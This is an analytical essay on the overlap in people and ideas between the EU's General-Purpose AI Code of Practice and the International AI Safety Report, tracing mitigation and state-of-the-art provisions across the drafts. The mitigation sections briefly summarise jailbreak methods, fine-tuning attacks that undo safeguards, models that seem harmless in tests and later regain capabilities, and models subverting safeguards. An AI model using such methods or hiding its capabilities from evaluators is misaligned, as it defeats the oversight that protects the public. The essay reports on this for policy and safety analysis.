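# The EU Code of Practice's Working Group 3 and the International AI Safety Report: shared people and shared science

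## The two projects and the people they shared, 2023 to autumn 2024

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) is a review of scientific research on advanced AI, written for governments. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Both concern general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many kinds of tasks, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, chairs the Report. He also chaired Working Group 3 (WG3), which drafted the Code's technical measures for reducing risk. Daniel Privitera, who runs the KIRA Center, an AI policy non-profit in Berlin, was lead writer of the Report's first two versions and a vice-chair of WG3.

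The overlap matters because each company that signs the Code (a Signatory) writes a document on how it assesses and mitigates risk (its Framework) and commits to follow the state of the art. The final Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, a higher bar than best practice. Someone has to judge where that forefront lies, and the Report is a prominent attempt to describe the research. Still, a shared chair does not establish that ideas passed from one document to the other. A citation or a shared office is a documented link. Similar passages are weaker evidence, since both groups of authors were reading much the same literature.

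### A scientific report for governments

The Report originated at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Thirty countries agreed there to support an independent, international account of what researchers know about the risks of the most advanced AI. As host, the UK commissioned Bengio to deliver it and supplied a secretariat through its AI Safety Institute, according to the UK government's page on the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, also provided secretariat staff.

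The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* came out in May 2024 for the second summit, held in Seoul, and had 75 contributing experts (Bengio, 2024). The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, had 96 in January 2025 (Bengio, 2025), and the second had over 100 in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Between yearly editions the team also issues shorter supplements called Key Updates.

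A writing group, mostly academics and researchers at non-profits, drafts the Report. Governments contribute through an Expert Advisory Panel. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN nominated its members for the interim report, and the OECD joined them for the January 2025 edition. The panel helped shape the scope and later commented on the full draft. Civil society groups and companies also reviewed the January 2025 edition, including the general-purpose model developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The writers kept full discretion over the content. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the Report, although its disclaimer describes it as a synthesis of existing research that does not represent his views or those of any government.

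The International AI Safety Report summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and what techniques exist to mitigate those risks. It does not recommend specific policies. Its coverage of mitigation techniques overlaps with the work of WG3. Bengio's interim report described methods that "developers can employ and regulators can require", and added that all of them have limitations. Recommending which methods regulators should require was outside its brief, but the drafters of the Code had to decide this.

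### A code for companies

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, with its rules for general-purpose models due to apply a year later. Some duties, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy, fall on every provider of such a model. Article 55 adds more for models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Their providers must:

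- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack
- track and report serious incidents

A model is presumed to belong in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, but its provider can try to rebut the presumption.

Article 56 requires the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, to encourage and facilitate a code that adds detail to these duties. Under the terms set out in the European AI Office's *Call for expression of interest* (2024), a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, or decline to sign and demonstrate it by other adequate means. The AI Office and the AI Board, on which the member states are represented, would assess whether the finished text was adequate. The Commission could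 then give the Code general validity across the EU, or write common rules itself if the Code was inadequate. The AI Office also wanted the Code to take account of international approaches, and gave as its example the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers, not the Report.

Four working groups divided the job. Working Group 1 covered transparency and copyright, which concern all providers. The other three dealt only with systemic risk. Working Group 2 covered identifying and assessing it, WG3 covered technical mitigation, and Working Group 4 covered companies' internal governance. Half of WG3's task was safety mitigations, which reduce harm from a model's behaviour or use, for instance by training it to refuse dangerous requests or by filtering its outputs. The other half was security mitigations, which protect a model from theft and from unauthorised access or release. The Report's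 early versions had whole sections on training and monitoring models but none on preventing model theft, so WG3 had less to draw on for security.

The chairs and vice-chairs drafted the Code, drawing on comments from participants and model providers. The AI Office appointed them and oversaw the process, and a contractor handled logistics. Nearly 1,000 participants joined a plenary, where they could comment on each draft in meetings or in writing within two weeks. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs, and the AI Office promised to share the minutes with everyone else. Zenner and Kutterer (2024), in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*, called the chairs and vice-chairs the "de facto pen holders". Kai Zenner ran the office of Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, and Cornelia Kutterer was a consultant and an adviser to SaferAI, an organisation that later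 reviewed the Report. Zenner and Kutterer traced the arrangement to the EU's code on disinformation. Auditors had found its 2018 version weak, and the Commission later pressed the participants to accept an independent academic as chair.

The chairs had influence over the Code, but the AI Office told them to reflect the submissions "as far as possible" while implementing the law convincingly. Its opening consultation alone brought in almost 430 submissions. This complicates any attempt to trace an idea in the Code back to the Report, because a chair might have introduced it, but so might any of several hundred other people who had read the Report or the papers behind it.

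### Who worked on both

All thirteen chairs and vice-chairs signed the opening statement of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), released in November 2024. Five of them held a formal role in the Report, and two more appear in its acknowledgements. The roles below come from the opening pages of each document, except for the division of Working Group 1 into transparency and copyright, which comes from the Commission's announcement.

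| Person | Code, from 30 September 2024 | Interim report, May 2024 | Report, January 2025 | Report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair, WG3 | Chair | Chair | Chair |
| Daniel Privitera | Vice-chair, WG3 | Lead writer | Lead writer | Special Adviser to the Chair, February–July 2025; then consultant to the Report team |
| Rishi Bommasani | Vice-chair, Working Group 1 (transparency) | Writing group | Writing group | Writing group |
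| Marietje Schaake | Chair, Working Group 4 | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
| Nuria Oliver | Co-chair, Working Group 1 (transparency) | Advisory panel member for Spain | Advisory panel member for Spain | Spain on the panel; no members named in the edition |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Vice-chair, WG3 | None | Thanked for support, comments and feedback | None |
| Markus Anderljung | Vice-chair, Working Group 4 | None | None | Informal reviewer |

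Bengio and Privitera were responsible for the whole Report. Bommasani was one of about thirty writers of the January 2025 edition, while Schaake and Oliver advised and commented. Rajkumar and Anderljung have only slight connections to the Report, and Anderljung's dates from after the Code was finished. The other six drafters (Alexander Peukert, Céline Castets-Renard, Matthias Samwald, Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl and Anka Reuel) are not listed as contributors to any of its three editions.

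Working Group 2, which covered risk identification and assessment, shared nobody with the Report, even though those subjects take up much of the Report. If the Code's passages on risk assessment resemble the Report as closely as its passages on mitigation do, shared personnel are a poor explanation for the resemblance. This is only a rough check, because the four groups worked closely together and all thirteen signed the whole draft.

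WG3 had the most ties to the Report, including some outside the formal roles. Rajkumar had been a researcher at Mila and, as an adviser to the UK's technology secretary, had co-founded the AI Safety Institute, which later hosted the Report's secretariat. Each of WG3's three leaders was therefore connected either to the Report or to the institutions behind it. Zacherl, in Working Group 2, had also helped build the AI Safety Institute's technical teams.

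The Commission was also linked to the Report through Juha Heikkilä, the EU's member of the Report's advisory panel. In May 2024 his listed affiliation was DG Connect, the Commission's digital policy department, and in Bengio's January 2025 edition it was the AI Office, which organised the Code. The AI Office therefore had one of its own people commenting on drafts of the Report, and it almost certainly knew about Bengio and Privitera's work on it. The panel had no control over the Report's text, and Heikkilä's place on it does not make him a drafter of the Code.

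Privitera was already lead writer of the Report when the Commission named him a vice-chair on 30 September 2024. Drafting of the Code began in October, and writing on the January 2025 Report continued until 5 December, so for about two months he led the writing of the Report while helping to draft the Code. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) is dated 14 November, during that overlap.

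Privitera then gave up the lead writer's job, which Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl held for the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues list him as Special Adviser to the Chair during that edition's planning phase, from February to July 2025, and as a consultant afterwards. He was therefore advising on the plans for the next Report while helping to finish the Code, which the Commission received on 10 July, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Influence could have run from the Code to the Report as easily as from the Report to the Code.

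### How the Commission chose the chairs

According to the European Commission, the AI Office opened its call on 30 July 2024 and closed it on 25 August. Academics and other independent experts could volunteer to chair a group. They needed expertise in the subject of at least one group and the ability to run a complicated drafting process. They could demonstrate their expertise through evidence such as publications, posts and research programmes. The AI Office also required that chairs have no financial or other interest that could affect their "independence, impartiality and objectivity". Applicants had to declare any direct or indirect interests related to the drafting, and the AI Office reserved the right to publish the declarations of those it appointed. The work was unpaid. Experts took part as individuals, not as representatives of their institutions, and did not need to be based in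 the EU.

Financial ties to AI companies are the obvious target of such a rule. It is less clear whether "other interest" includes having written a scientific review that the Code might cite, and the AI Office gave no guidance on this. An author has some stake in seeing the work used, but banning experts with relevant publications would have contradicted the expertise criterion in the same call.

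The Commission announced the thirteen names on 30 September, the day of the first plenary. In its notice, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted, it said it had prioritised expertise and independence while ensuring geographical diversity and gender balance. In the short biographies it also published, Privitera's introduced him as lead writer of the International Scientific Report, and Oliver's mentioned her seat on the advisory panel. The biographies of Bengio, Bommasani and Schaake did not mention the Report. Bengio's focused on deep learning, the Turing Award and his posts in Montréal. The Commission thus publicly presented work on the Report as a credential for two of the five people who had done it, but did not say how much that work had counted in the selection.

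Before the Commission announced the chairs, three members of the European Parliament asked how it was selecting them. They were Voss, Svenja Hahn and Kim van Sparrentak, from the centre-right, liberal and green groups. Bertuzzi (2024) reported their questions on 24 September in *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs*, adding that a change in the Commission's leadership might have disrupted the appointments. According to Kroet (2024), in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code*, they also asked how the chairs could deliver an adequate Code in so little time. The Commission had not replied by the day it announced the names. Parltrack's *Written questions of Svenja Hahn* includes a question on the same appointments dated 5 December 2024, which may be the September question, registered late, or a follow-up. It is unclear whether the Commission ever answered.

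The claim that the three objected to experts from outside the EU seems to rest on an ambiguous phrase. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* reported that they had questioned the "timing and international expertise" of the working group leaders, which could equally mean that they feared there would be too little international expertise. The second reading fits the rest of the record better. Earlier in 2024, the three had told the Commission in *Selection procedure for and profile of the director* (Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss, 2024) that the director of the AI Office should be "an international expert in the field". A month before the appointments, Kutterer and Zenner, Voss's head of office, had argued that a significant number of internationally renowned chairs would be "a win for the EU", provided that EU representation was also strong.

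The Commission's choices roughly matched that advice. Ten of the thirteen were EU nationals, though several of them worked at universities in Britain or North America. The other three were Bommasani, who is American, and Bengio and Rajkumar, who are Canadian. WG3 was the only group in which most leaders were not EU nationals, so an objection based on nationality would have applied to it first.

Zenner and Kutterer worried about balance because they expected the model providers to dominate the drafting through their extra workshops. They saw independent chairs as the safeguard, and wanted them to produce a Code reflecting "a pragmatic interpretation of the state of the art", which fairly describes WG3's job. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, a commentary on another EU expert body, later credited much of the Code's adoption to the vice-chairs,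 who "brought hands-on expertise and put in countless hours". This is one commentator's impression of all eight vice-chairs, only three of whom had a formal or informal part in the Report by the time the Code was finished.

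## The interim report and the first two drafts, May to December 2024

When drafting of the Code began in October 2024, the interim report was the only published edition of the Report. Bengio and Privitera were already working on the next edition and knew more than they had published, but most people who commented on the Code's first two drafts had access only to the interim report.

### What the interim report found about mitigation

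Bengio's interim report reviewed the state of risk mitigation in May 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra were the leading models. It found many techniques that reduced risk but none that could prove a system safe.

Many of the techniques change how a model behaves. Developers fine-tune a model by training it further on examples and ratings from people. The raters make mistakes, and a model that learns to win their approval may pander to users instead of telling them the truth. The human feedback is also tiny compared with the trillions of data points in the original training, so fine-tuning may leave harmful knowledge in place. In adversarial training, developers devise attacks on their own model and train it to resist them. Attackers could typically still find successful inputs with "low to moderate effort", and training against some attacks sometimes made a language model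 weaker against others. Machine unlearning is meant to remove a specific capability, such as knowledge that would help someone make a bioweapon. It was often unreliable and could damage useful knowledge. Researchers studying models' inner workings had explained how very small networks perform very simple tasks, but their methods were not yet competitive for practical work on large models.

Developers can also put safeguards around the model without changing it. Filters could stop a significant share of attacks before they reached the model and some harmful outputs before they reached the user, though attackers could get past them. A human can check a model's high-stakes decisions but cannot review every reply in a chat service with millions of users. The interim report covers bias and privacy in separate sections. No single technique ensured fairness, and existing privacy tools did not scale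 to large models.

The interim report said that computer scientists could not guarantee even that "System X will not do Y". Some researchers hoped to design AI with quantitative safety guarantees, meaning mathematical bounds on its behaviour, but nobody could do this for the general-purpose models of the time. The report instead suggested defence in depth, which means using several independent safeguards so that if one fails, the others still work. It also described a growing practice among developers of setting capability thresholds in advance and deciding which mitigations a model would need on reaching each one. It said more work was needed to find out whether this kept risk at an acceptable level.

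### Measure 12 of the first draft

WG3 based its part of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on a similar system of thresholds. A Signatory would sort the dangerous capabilities and other sources of risk in its models into tiers of severity. One tier had to mark the point at which risk would be intolerable without safeguards. Measure 12 required the Signatory to state in its Framework which safety and security mitigations each tier required. At a minimum, these had to keep risk below the intolerable level, and the Signatory had to explain how it would reduce risk further.

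The drafters gave only three broad examples of safety mitigations: changing the model's behaviour, placing safeguards around it, and giving other people tools to protect themselves. They were more specific about measures to protect a model's unreleased weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run the model. These examples included hardware protection, access controls and screening for insider threats. Both of the drafters' open questions on Measure 12 were about cybersecurity standards.

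Sub-Measure 12.3 comes closest to the interim report's findings. It required Signatories to describe the limitations of existing mitigations and state where no appropriate mitigation yet existed for a tier of risk. Measure 14 required each Signatory to set conditions under which it would not proceed with a model. A company that admitted to a gap might therefore have had to stop until it found better mitigations or could use a cost-benefit analysis to justify going ahead.

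These provisions make sense if one accepts the interim report's view of the field, but they are weak evidence that the drafters borrowed from it. The interim report described capability thresholds as something companies already used, so the drafters could have taken the idea directly from the companies. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, later judged that the third draft drew largely on companies' existing practices and voluntary international commitments.

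### "State of the art" in the second draft

The chairs released the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) on 19 December, after receiving 354 submissions on the first draft. They now gave safety mitigations and security mitigations their own commitments, numbered 11 and 12. Commitment 11 newly required safety mitigations to be state of the art. Article 55 of the AI Act applies that phrase to the protocols and tools for evaluating models, and the drafters chose to extend it to mitigations.

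Measure 11.2 defines the term as requiring a mitigation to "best reflect the relevant findings of research, technology, and experience" and to draw on the best procedures known for reducing systemic risk. The drafters added that qualifying mitigations do not always reduce every risk the most. Signatories should act in proportion to the risk, concentrate on the highest tiers, and consider any benefits lost.

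The definition does not specify who decides which findings are relevant or which procedures are best known. The drafters were more specific about model evaluations, which Working Group 2 covered. Measure 10.2 counts an evaluation method as state of the art if most AI safety researchers would accept it as among the best available. A review such as the Report could help apply that test. The drafters also proposed numerical targets, for instance that 80% of evaluations used for the highest risk tier should be state of the art. Commitment 11 had no targets, although the drafters warned that missing indicators might only reflect a lack of time.

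Measure 11.1 lists six kinds of safety mitigation. Signatories had to use state-of-the-art mitigations and were "encouraged to consider" these six as ways to do so. The table pairs each item with the nearest finding in the interim report.

| Mitigation in Measure 11.1 | Nearest finding in the interim report |
|---|---|
| Filtering and cleaning training data | Discussed mainly as a remedy for bias; removing toxic material can itself skew the data |
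| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | Significantly reduces some risks, but attackers can defeat it |
| Changing behaviour, such as training a model to refuse requests | Improves safety, but human error limits it and attackers can find ways round it |
| Restricting deployment, such as to vetted users | Limiting access or uses can help; no assessment of vetting users |
| Countermeasures and safety tools for other actors | Watermarks help to identify AI-generated content, but moderately skilled users can get round them |
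| High-assurance quantitative safety guarantees | Not possible with current general-purpose models |

The last row is odd because, seven months after Bengio's team reported that nobody could provide quantitative safety guarantees, his working group listed them among the mitigations for companies to consider. The two texts are compatible if the drafters meant the guarantees as a research goal, which would fit their wish for the Code to suit future models and encourage companies to advance the state of the art. Even so, the drafters could not have derived this item from the interim report's assessment of what worked. The phrase "quantitative safety guarantees" appears in both documents, but the drafters could have taken it from the published research that the interim report summarised.

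Some respondents had asked which mitigations the Code required. The drafters replied that the field was still developing and had "few established solutions that are known to work". They preferred to judge companies by outcomes because a fixed set of mitigations might become outdated or even counterproductive. Their reasoning closely matches the interim report's conclusion that all existing methods have limitations, but most specialists would have said the same in 2024, and the drafters cited no source for it.

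The drafters did not follow the interim report's main practical suggestion, which was to use layers of independent safeguards because no single one was reliable. Commitment 11 did not direct Signatories to combine the six kinds of mitigation. Measure 4.3 did keep the duty to admit gaps. It required a Framework to describe the conditions under which mitigations could fail and, where appropriate, to state that no mitigations yet existed for a tier.

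WG3's part of the second draft names outside sources. Commitment 12 requires security in line with SL3, a benchmark from the American research organisation RAND for protection against well-resourced non-state attackers. Its measures refer to a series of technical standards. Commitment 13 cites the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies. Commitments 11 to 13 do not mention the Report.

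### The citation in Measure 3.1

The only explicit citation of the Report known from these two drafts is in Measure 3.1 of the second, which explains how the drafters chose the systemic risks that every Signatory must address. They listed ten considerations. Some came from the legal definition of systemic risk and others concerned the nature of the harm, such as whether it would be irreversible. One consideration, "coverage", asks whether major international frameworks and guidance sufficiently recognise the risk. The drafters gave four examples of such documents:

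- the Hiroshima Process code of conduct
- the interim report
- an interim report by the UN's advisory body on AI
- an OECD paper on future AI risks and benefits

This link is documented but narrow, because it concerns which risks belong in the Code, not how companies should mitigate them. Identifying risks was Working Group 2's subject, and that group shared nobody with the Report. Article 56 of the AI Act required the Code to take international approaches into account, so the drafters had a legal reason to cite such documents whoever chaired WG3.

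A risk's inclusion in the listed international documents is also a poor guide to the strength of the evidence for it. Bias, biological weapons and loss of human control all passed this coverage test. The interim report described bias as a well-evidenced and unsolved problem. It found no strong evidence that the AI of May 2024 could help people make biological weapons, and broad agreement that such AI could not yet escape human control.

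### From six risks to four

The list of mandatory risks shrank during the drafting. The final safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) kept four of the original six.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Listed | Listed | Listed |
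| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed as loss of human oversight | Listed |
| Automated AI research | Listed | Merged into loss of human oversight | No separate entry |
| Manipulation | Listed, including misinformation | Listed, with a narrower description | Listed |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Listed, excluding intentional misuse | Not listed |

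The drop from six to five resulted mostly from a merger. The removal of discrimination in the third draft, in March 2025, caused the row.

Critics had complained about the balance of the list from the start. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights organisation, argued that the drafters had given weight to theoretical risks because of their potentially catastrophic scope. It asked them to weigh probability and severity explicitly and to broaden the entry on discrimination, where it saw evidence of serious bias in existing models. The Dutch organisation ALLAI (2024) proposed seven additions, including job displacement, environmental damage and broad effects on fundamental rights. These proposals were closer to the interim report than the Code's list was, since the report covered labour markets, market concentration, the environment, bias and privacy.

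The drafters responded in the second draft with a separate list of "additional risks for consideration", which included privacy infringements, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Signatories had to consider these risks but did not have to treat them as systemic. The third draft added discrimination to the optional risks.

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that companies had to define risk tiers, including an unacceptable one, only for the selected risks. External assessors had to examine only the risks the company had identified. Since mitigations depended on tiers, leaving a risk off the list largely removed it from WG3's part of the Code as well. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups added that companies could withhold information about optional risks from the businesses building on their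 models. Fortune (2025) reported that EU lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act accused the drafters of presenting mandatory duties as "entirely voluntary" and called the change "dangerous, undemocratic".

CDT quoted the drafters as replying that the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as the EU's data protection and digital platform rules. CDT answered that most of the AI Act's rights protections apply to finished AI systems, not to the models inside them. The Digital Services Act's risk assessments cover only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act requires no assessment of fundamental rights.

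The underlying disagreement was about the law. The AI Act ties systemic risk to a model's "high-impact capabilities", and the drafters took this to exclude harms with other causes, a reading with some basis in the text. Their second draft had traced discrimination to a model's "propensities", or tendencies, which made it hard to keep under a test based on capabilities. But the Act's definition of systemic risk also lists fundamental rights among the things such a risk can harm. CDT also cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If that pattern is general, discrimination can grow with capability, and the two are harder to separate than the drafters assumed.

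Industry groups, by contrast, objected mainly to the burden of the Code. Euronews (2025) reported that the technology lobby group CCIA objected to "burdensome external risk assessments" in the third draft, and that DOT Europe, which represents internet companies, thought some provisions still went beyond the AI Act. Euronews did not quote either group asking for a shorter list of risks. Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared models, did criticise the list in its comments, *EU AI Act*, and came closer to civil society's position. It wanted companies to focus on more immediate concerns instead of predicting the technology years ahead.

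Neither CDT's analysis of the third draft nor the Ada Lovelace Institute's statement, which complained that the range of risks "has been narrowed", blamed the Report or the people who worked on it, though others may have done so among the hundreds of submissions. CDT cited the January 2025 Report in criticising the Code, because the Report classed privacy and environmental harms as systemic risks. That comparison is slightly unfair to the drafters, since the Report used "systemic" for broad effects on society and the AI Act gives the word a narrower legal meaning. But the Report covered a much wider range of risks than the drafters did, which is evidence against the idea that it led them to drop discrimination.

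Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member of the advisory panel, had put a related complaint about the interim report on record in May 2024. He said it should have covered fundamental rights assessments and their role in mitigating risks before AI systems are deployed, and called their absence a "significant omission".

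## The full Report and the final Code, January to July 2025

Bengio's team published the first full edition of the Report in January 2025, between the Code's second and third drafts. The drafters and everyone who commented on their work then had almost six months to use it.

### What the January 2025 Report found about mitigation

The full International AI Safety Report supported the interim report's main conclusion with more evidence. It found that developers had made progress in training safer models, but that no method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe behaviour.

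Part of the problem was that training still relied on human approval. The Report cited one study in which training for approval made mistakes on hard questions harder to spot without making the answers more accurate. Some researchers hoped to help human judges by having a model debate itself. Early results were positive on a simple reading task and mixed on other tasks, such as mathematics problems.

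Safeguards also failed under attack. Users could "jailbreak" a model, or get past its refusals, by writing a request in cipher, hiding it in a coding task or translating it into a language scarce in the training data. The leading models of the time resisted most published tricks, but people kept finding new ones, and got round the safety training of OpenAI's o1 within days of its release. Fine-tuning was even more effective, and ten harmful examples could undo the safeguards of GPT-3.5. Machine unlearning often hid dangerous knowledge without removing it, so a model could seem harmless in tests and later regain the capability. The Report judged that attackers still had the advantage.

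The Report was more positive about monitoring. Software can inspect a model's inputs, outputs and internal states and block anything suspicious, and developers can log what an AI agent does or run it in an isolated environment. The Report found few technical barriers to using many of these tools more widely. However, moderately skilled users could often get past them, and nobody had good measurements of how well they worked in practice. In one study, a system blocked over 95% of attacks of a given type after seeing a single example. The Report called it "critical" to require live monitoring and rapid response for potentially dangerous systems, which comes close to a policy recommendation, although the Report is not supposed to make any.

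The Report again suggested defence in depth, comparing it to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infectious disease. Some layers can sit outside the model, such as controls on the laboratory materials an attacker would need. The Report warned that this approach helps with accidents and misuse but is not generally enough to address broader effects on society.

The January edition also described an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for proof, a sudden jump in capabilities could leave society unprepared. The Report mentioned risk management frameworks that might ease the dilemma, some of which trigger mitigations when new evidence of risk appears, while others require developers to provide evidence of safety before release.

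The final Code uses both approaches. Samwald and colleagues keep the earlier drafts' risk tiers and require Signatories to justify in writing, before a model goes on the market, why its risks are acceptable. Recital (g) adds the precautionary principle for risks that the available data cannot fully assess. This fits the Report's account of the dilemma, but the drafters could have drawn on other sources, including company practice and EU law, where the precautionary principle is well established.

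### The state of the art, from the third draft to the final Code

The chairs released the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) on 11 March, after receiving 336 submissions on the second draft. They dropped the numerical targets and moved the detailed measures into separate documents. Commitment II.4 called for state-of-the-art model evaluations. Commitment II.1, on Frameworks, called for measures that would keep risk within acceptable levels, without using the phrase "state-of-the-art".

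The third draft explains most clearly why the drafters wanted a standard that could change over time. AI was changing rapidly, and they wanted the AI Office to be able to improve its assessments as new information arrived. One way to do this was to refer companies to "dynamic sources of information" that they could be expected to monitor, such as incident databases, consensus standards, risk registers, state-of-the-art risk management frameworks and AI Office guidance. The drafters also wanted companies to compete in advancing the state of the art, and to get credit for less burdensome methods that were at least as safe.

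The Report had made a similar point in January, calling AI training "a moving target for regulation" and warning that a rule could be outdated by the time it took effect. The Report would qualify as a dynamic source because it is updated regularly, but the Code does not list it as an example.

The final Code defines "best practice" as what the providers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The state of the art goes beyond best practice. An "appropriate" measure is suitable and necessary for its purpose, and it may involve best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

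This is a higher standard than the one in December. Under Measure 4.6 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a state-of-the-art Framework took other companies' published Frameworks into account but did not have to be the most thorough or the most conservative. The final definition omits that qualification. Companies also cannot set the standard simply by agreeing among themselves, because whatever they agree on is only best practice.

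In Recital (a), Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. The word "conclusively" makes this exception hard to use. The International AI Safety Report still found no way to guarantee how a system would behave, and warned that a model could pass the available tests and still be unsafe. The exception probably helps most with models that are too weak to pose the risk.

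Five measures apply the standard directly:

- **Measure 1.1:** create a state-of-the-art Framework.
- **Measure 1.3:** keep the Framework at least state of the art, and reassess it every 12 months or sooner if, for example, mitigations become much less effective.
- **Measure 3.2:** run at least state-of-the-art model evaluations, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour.
- **Measure 3.3:** use at least state-of-the-art methods to model how a risk could lead to harm.
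- **Measure 3.4:** use at least state-of-the-art methods to estimate the probability and severity of that harm.

Measure 3.4 of the Code asks for state-of-the-art risk estimates, which the science could barely support. The International AI Safety Report found no viable way to rigorously quantify the risk of unforeseen failures in large general-purpose systems. The Code's drafters allowed for this by accepting informed judgements expressed in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", even without a number.

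Most of these rules concern risk assessment, which was Working Group 2's subject rather than WG3's, but some of the closest matches between the Report and the Code are in this area. The Report criticizes companies for sometimes giving evaluators only a few days to test a new model, and says evaluators need versions of models without the trained refusals. Appendix 3.4 of the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations and gives evaluation teams access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Working Group 2 may have read the Report or already known about these complaints, so the two texts could be this similar without a shared chair.

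### Why safety mitigations only have to be "appropriate"

In December, the drafters required safety mitigations to be state of the art. Measure 5.1 of the final Code instead requires them to be appropriate, which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. Signatories must take into account how they release the model, because a developer cannot stop people from fine-tuning a model they have downloaded. Under recital (a), an appropriate mitigation will often still have to be state of the art, but the test in Measure 5.1 itself is whether the mitigation works well enough for the risk.

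Samwald and colleagues do not explain the change, but the January findings suggest one possible reason. If attackers can defeat the best known defence with moderate effort, a company could satisfy a state-of-the-art requirement by adopting that defence and still leave the risk too high. Requiring sufficient robustness deals with this problem, and Measure 4.2 forbids the company to proceed until the risk is acceptable. For evaluations, it makes more sense to set a standard for the method, because nobody can check directly whether a test has found every danger. But the drafters may also simply have wanted to give companies more flexibility.

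The Code does not define "sufficiently robust", which leaves a Signatory some freedom to choose its safeguards. It is more precise about outsiders who try to steal a model. Non-state attackers, for instance, are described as comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The Code has no such profile for a person attempting a jailbreak, but Appendix 3 requires evaluators to match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model and to test its mitigations with at least state-of-the-art techniques.

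Two of the Report's themes are weaker in the final text than one might expect. Measure 5.1 does not require several independent layers of defence, although Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that allows for people circumventing the mitigations. Signatories must still describe the limitations of their mitigations to the AI Office, but the drafters removed the explicit duty in the first two drafts to state where no mitigation yet existed for a tier of risk.

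### The eight examples in Measure 5.1

Measure 5.1 lists eight examples of safety mitigations. The table shows which were already in the second draft and what Bengio's team wrote about each in January 2025.

| Example in Measure 5.1 | In the second draft? | January 2025 Report |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering and cleaning training data | Yes | Reducing harmful content can be part of safe design; removing personal data is useful but incomplete |
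| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | Yes | Can catch a significant share of harmful cases, but moderately skilled users can often get past it |
| Changing behaviour, such as training a model to refuse requests | Yes | Helps, but attackers keep finding ways round it |
| Staging access, such as starting with vetted users | Yes, as restricted deployment | Lets developers learn from real use before full release; they cannot recall weights once public |
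| Safety tools for other actors | Yes | Watermarks identify AI-generated content well until someone tampers with them |
| High-assurance quantitative safety guarantees | Yes | Not yet demonstrated for general-purpose AI |
| Techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents, such as model identification | No | Developers could attach identifiers to an AI system's actions and keep activity logs |
| Other emerging mitigations, such as making a model's written reasoning transparent | No | Models' explanations of their decisions can mislead; researchers are trying to make them more reliable |

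The drafters released the first six examples a month before the Report was published. The examples could have come from its unpublished text, which Bengio's team finished two weeks before the second draft of the Code came out, but the interim report and the research literature had already covered most of the same material.

Only the last two examples could have come from the published Report. The one on agents is the better match, since both documents mention identification. But the drafters also listed specialised communication protocols, which the Report's chapters on mitigation do not discuss, and the Report's discussion of identifiers drew on earlier papers. The eighth example matches less closely. The Report presents chains of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes out while solving a problem, mainly as a way to improve performance. The drafters wanted to use them for oversight,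 and to have defences against models that subvert their own safeguards. These additions may owe more to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which Bengio discussed in a late note to the January edition.

### Quantitative guarantees and Bengio's own research

The sixth example best tests whether the drafters followed the Report's assessment of the evidence or the interests of the Report's chair. According to the January edition, a system with a quantitative safety guarantee would need a specification of which outcomes are unacceptable, a model of the world that predicts what each possible action would cause, and a verifier that checks a proposed action against those predictions before the system takes it.

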